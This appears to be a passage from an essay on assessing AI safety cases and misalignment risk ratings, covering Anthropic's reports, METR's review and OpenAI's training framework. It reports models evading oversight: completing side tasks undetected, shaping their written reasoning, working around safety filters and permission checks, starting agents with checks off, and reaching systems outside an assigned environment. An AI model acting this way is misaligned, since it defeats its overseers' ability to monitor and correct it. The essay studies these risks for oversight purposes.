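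Anthropic raised its rating because of the incidents but said its arguments "likely still support" the lower one. The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust the argument, so The Next Web's interpretation of the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence is misleading. The assessor who was 95% sure of a 1 in 10,000 limit put the overall probability of a catastrophe at about 6 in 10,000. If the incidents reduce her confidence to 85%, that probability rises to about 16 in 10,000. Anthropic was therefore right to raise the rating, even if its best guess about the models hadn't changed.

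Anthropic may have to revise the rating again. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, points out that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. A reader can't tell what in those transcripts would change Anthropic's mind.

In April, Anthropic corrected an argument in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview without changing the rating. Three days after publication, it clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. An assessor who had relied on the original wording would have had reason to be less confident.

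Ratings can also depend on one another. Anthropic justified the July rating of Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to save work, but any doubt about Fable 5 then applies to Opus 5. When one model meets a withdrawal condition, that should therefore trigger a review of every model whose safety case refers to it.

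### What outside reviewers added

METR (2026) reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 before the incidents and agreed that the risk was very low. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak, and its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are mainly evidence about smaller failures that people would have noticed. Anyone who treats them as evidence of safety also has to lower their confidence in similar models when incidents occur later.

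The August report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote his commentary. He thought "low" was the right rating but disagreed with parts of the argument. He doubted that ruling out eight listed pathways to catastrophe was enough, since the developer had prepared for those eight and a real failure might take another route. He suggested that such a list would be more convincing if it included pathways the developer hadn't specifically prepared for.

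Mowshowitz also points to the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Two weeks later, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing side tasks undetected and controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treated these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and kept the rating at "low". That may be correct, but the August report would have been easier to judge if it had named a test score at which the first claim would no longer hold.

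The September document contains one figure an assessor could use. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If Anthropic adopted 1 in 10,000 as a limit for its next model, a running score could test it. The limit is a hundred times higher than Claim A's, so the test would need a hundredth as many cases. About 3,300 responses without such behaviour would be good evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The count would still miss whatever the monitoring missed, so outsiders would need to check some responses themselves.

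### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's position in July was harder to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. It is unclear whether an agent in a test is one of those cases, so an assessor can't say whether the Hugging Face incident was a failure of the framework or outside its scope.

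A safety case that begins at release can miss this kind of incident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, applies safety cases to training. A claim about training could limit how often an agent gets access to any system outside its assigned environment. Developers run enormous numbers of training episodes, so they could test that claim quickly. The withdrawal condition would be a rule for stopping the run.

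Stopping a large run is expensive, so the person who reads the score shouldn't be the person responsible for finishing the model on time. The model also changes throughout training, so harmless episodes from the first week are weak evidence about what it will do in the last week, when it is more capable. The assessor would therefore have to divide her stake among short periods and start a new bet in each.
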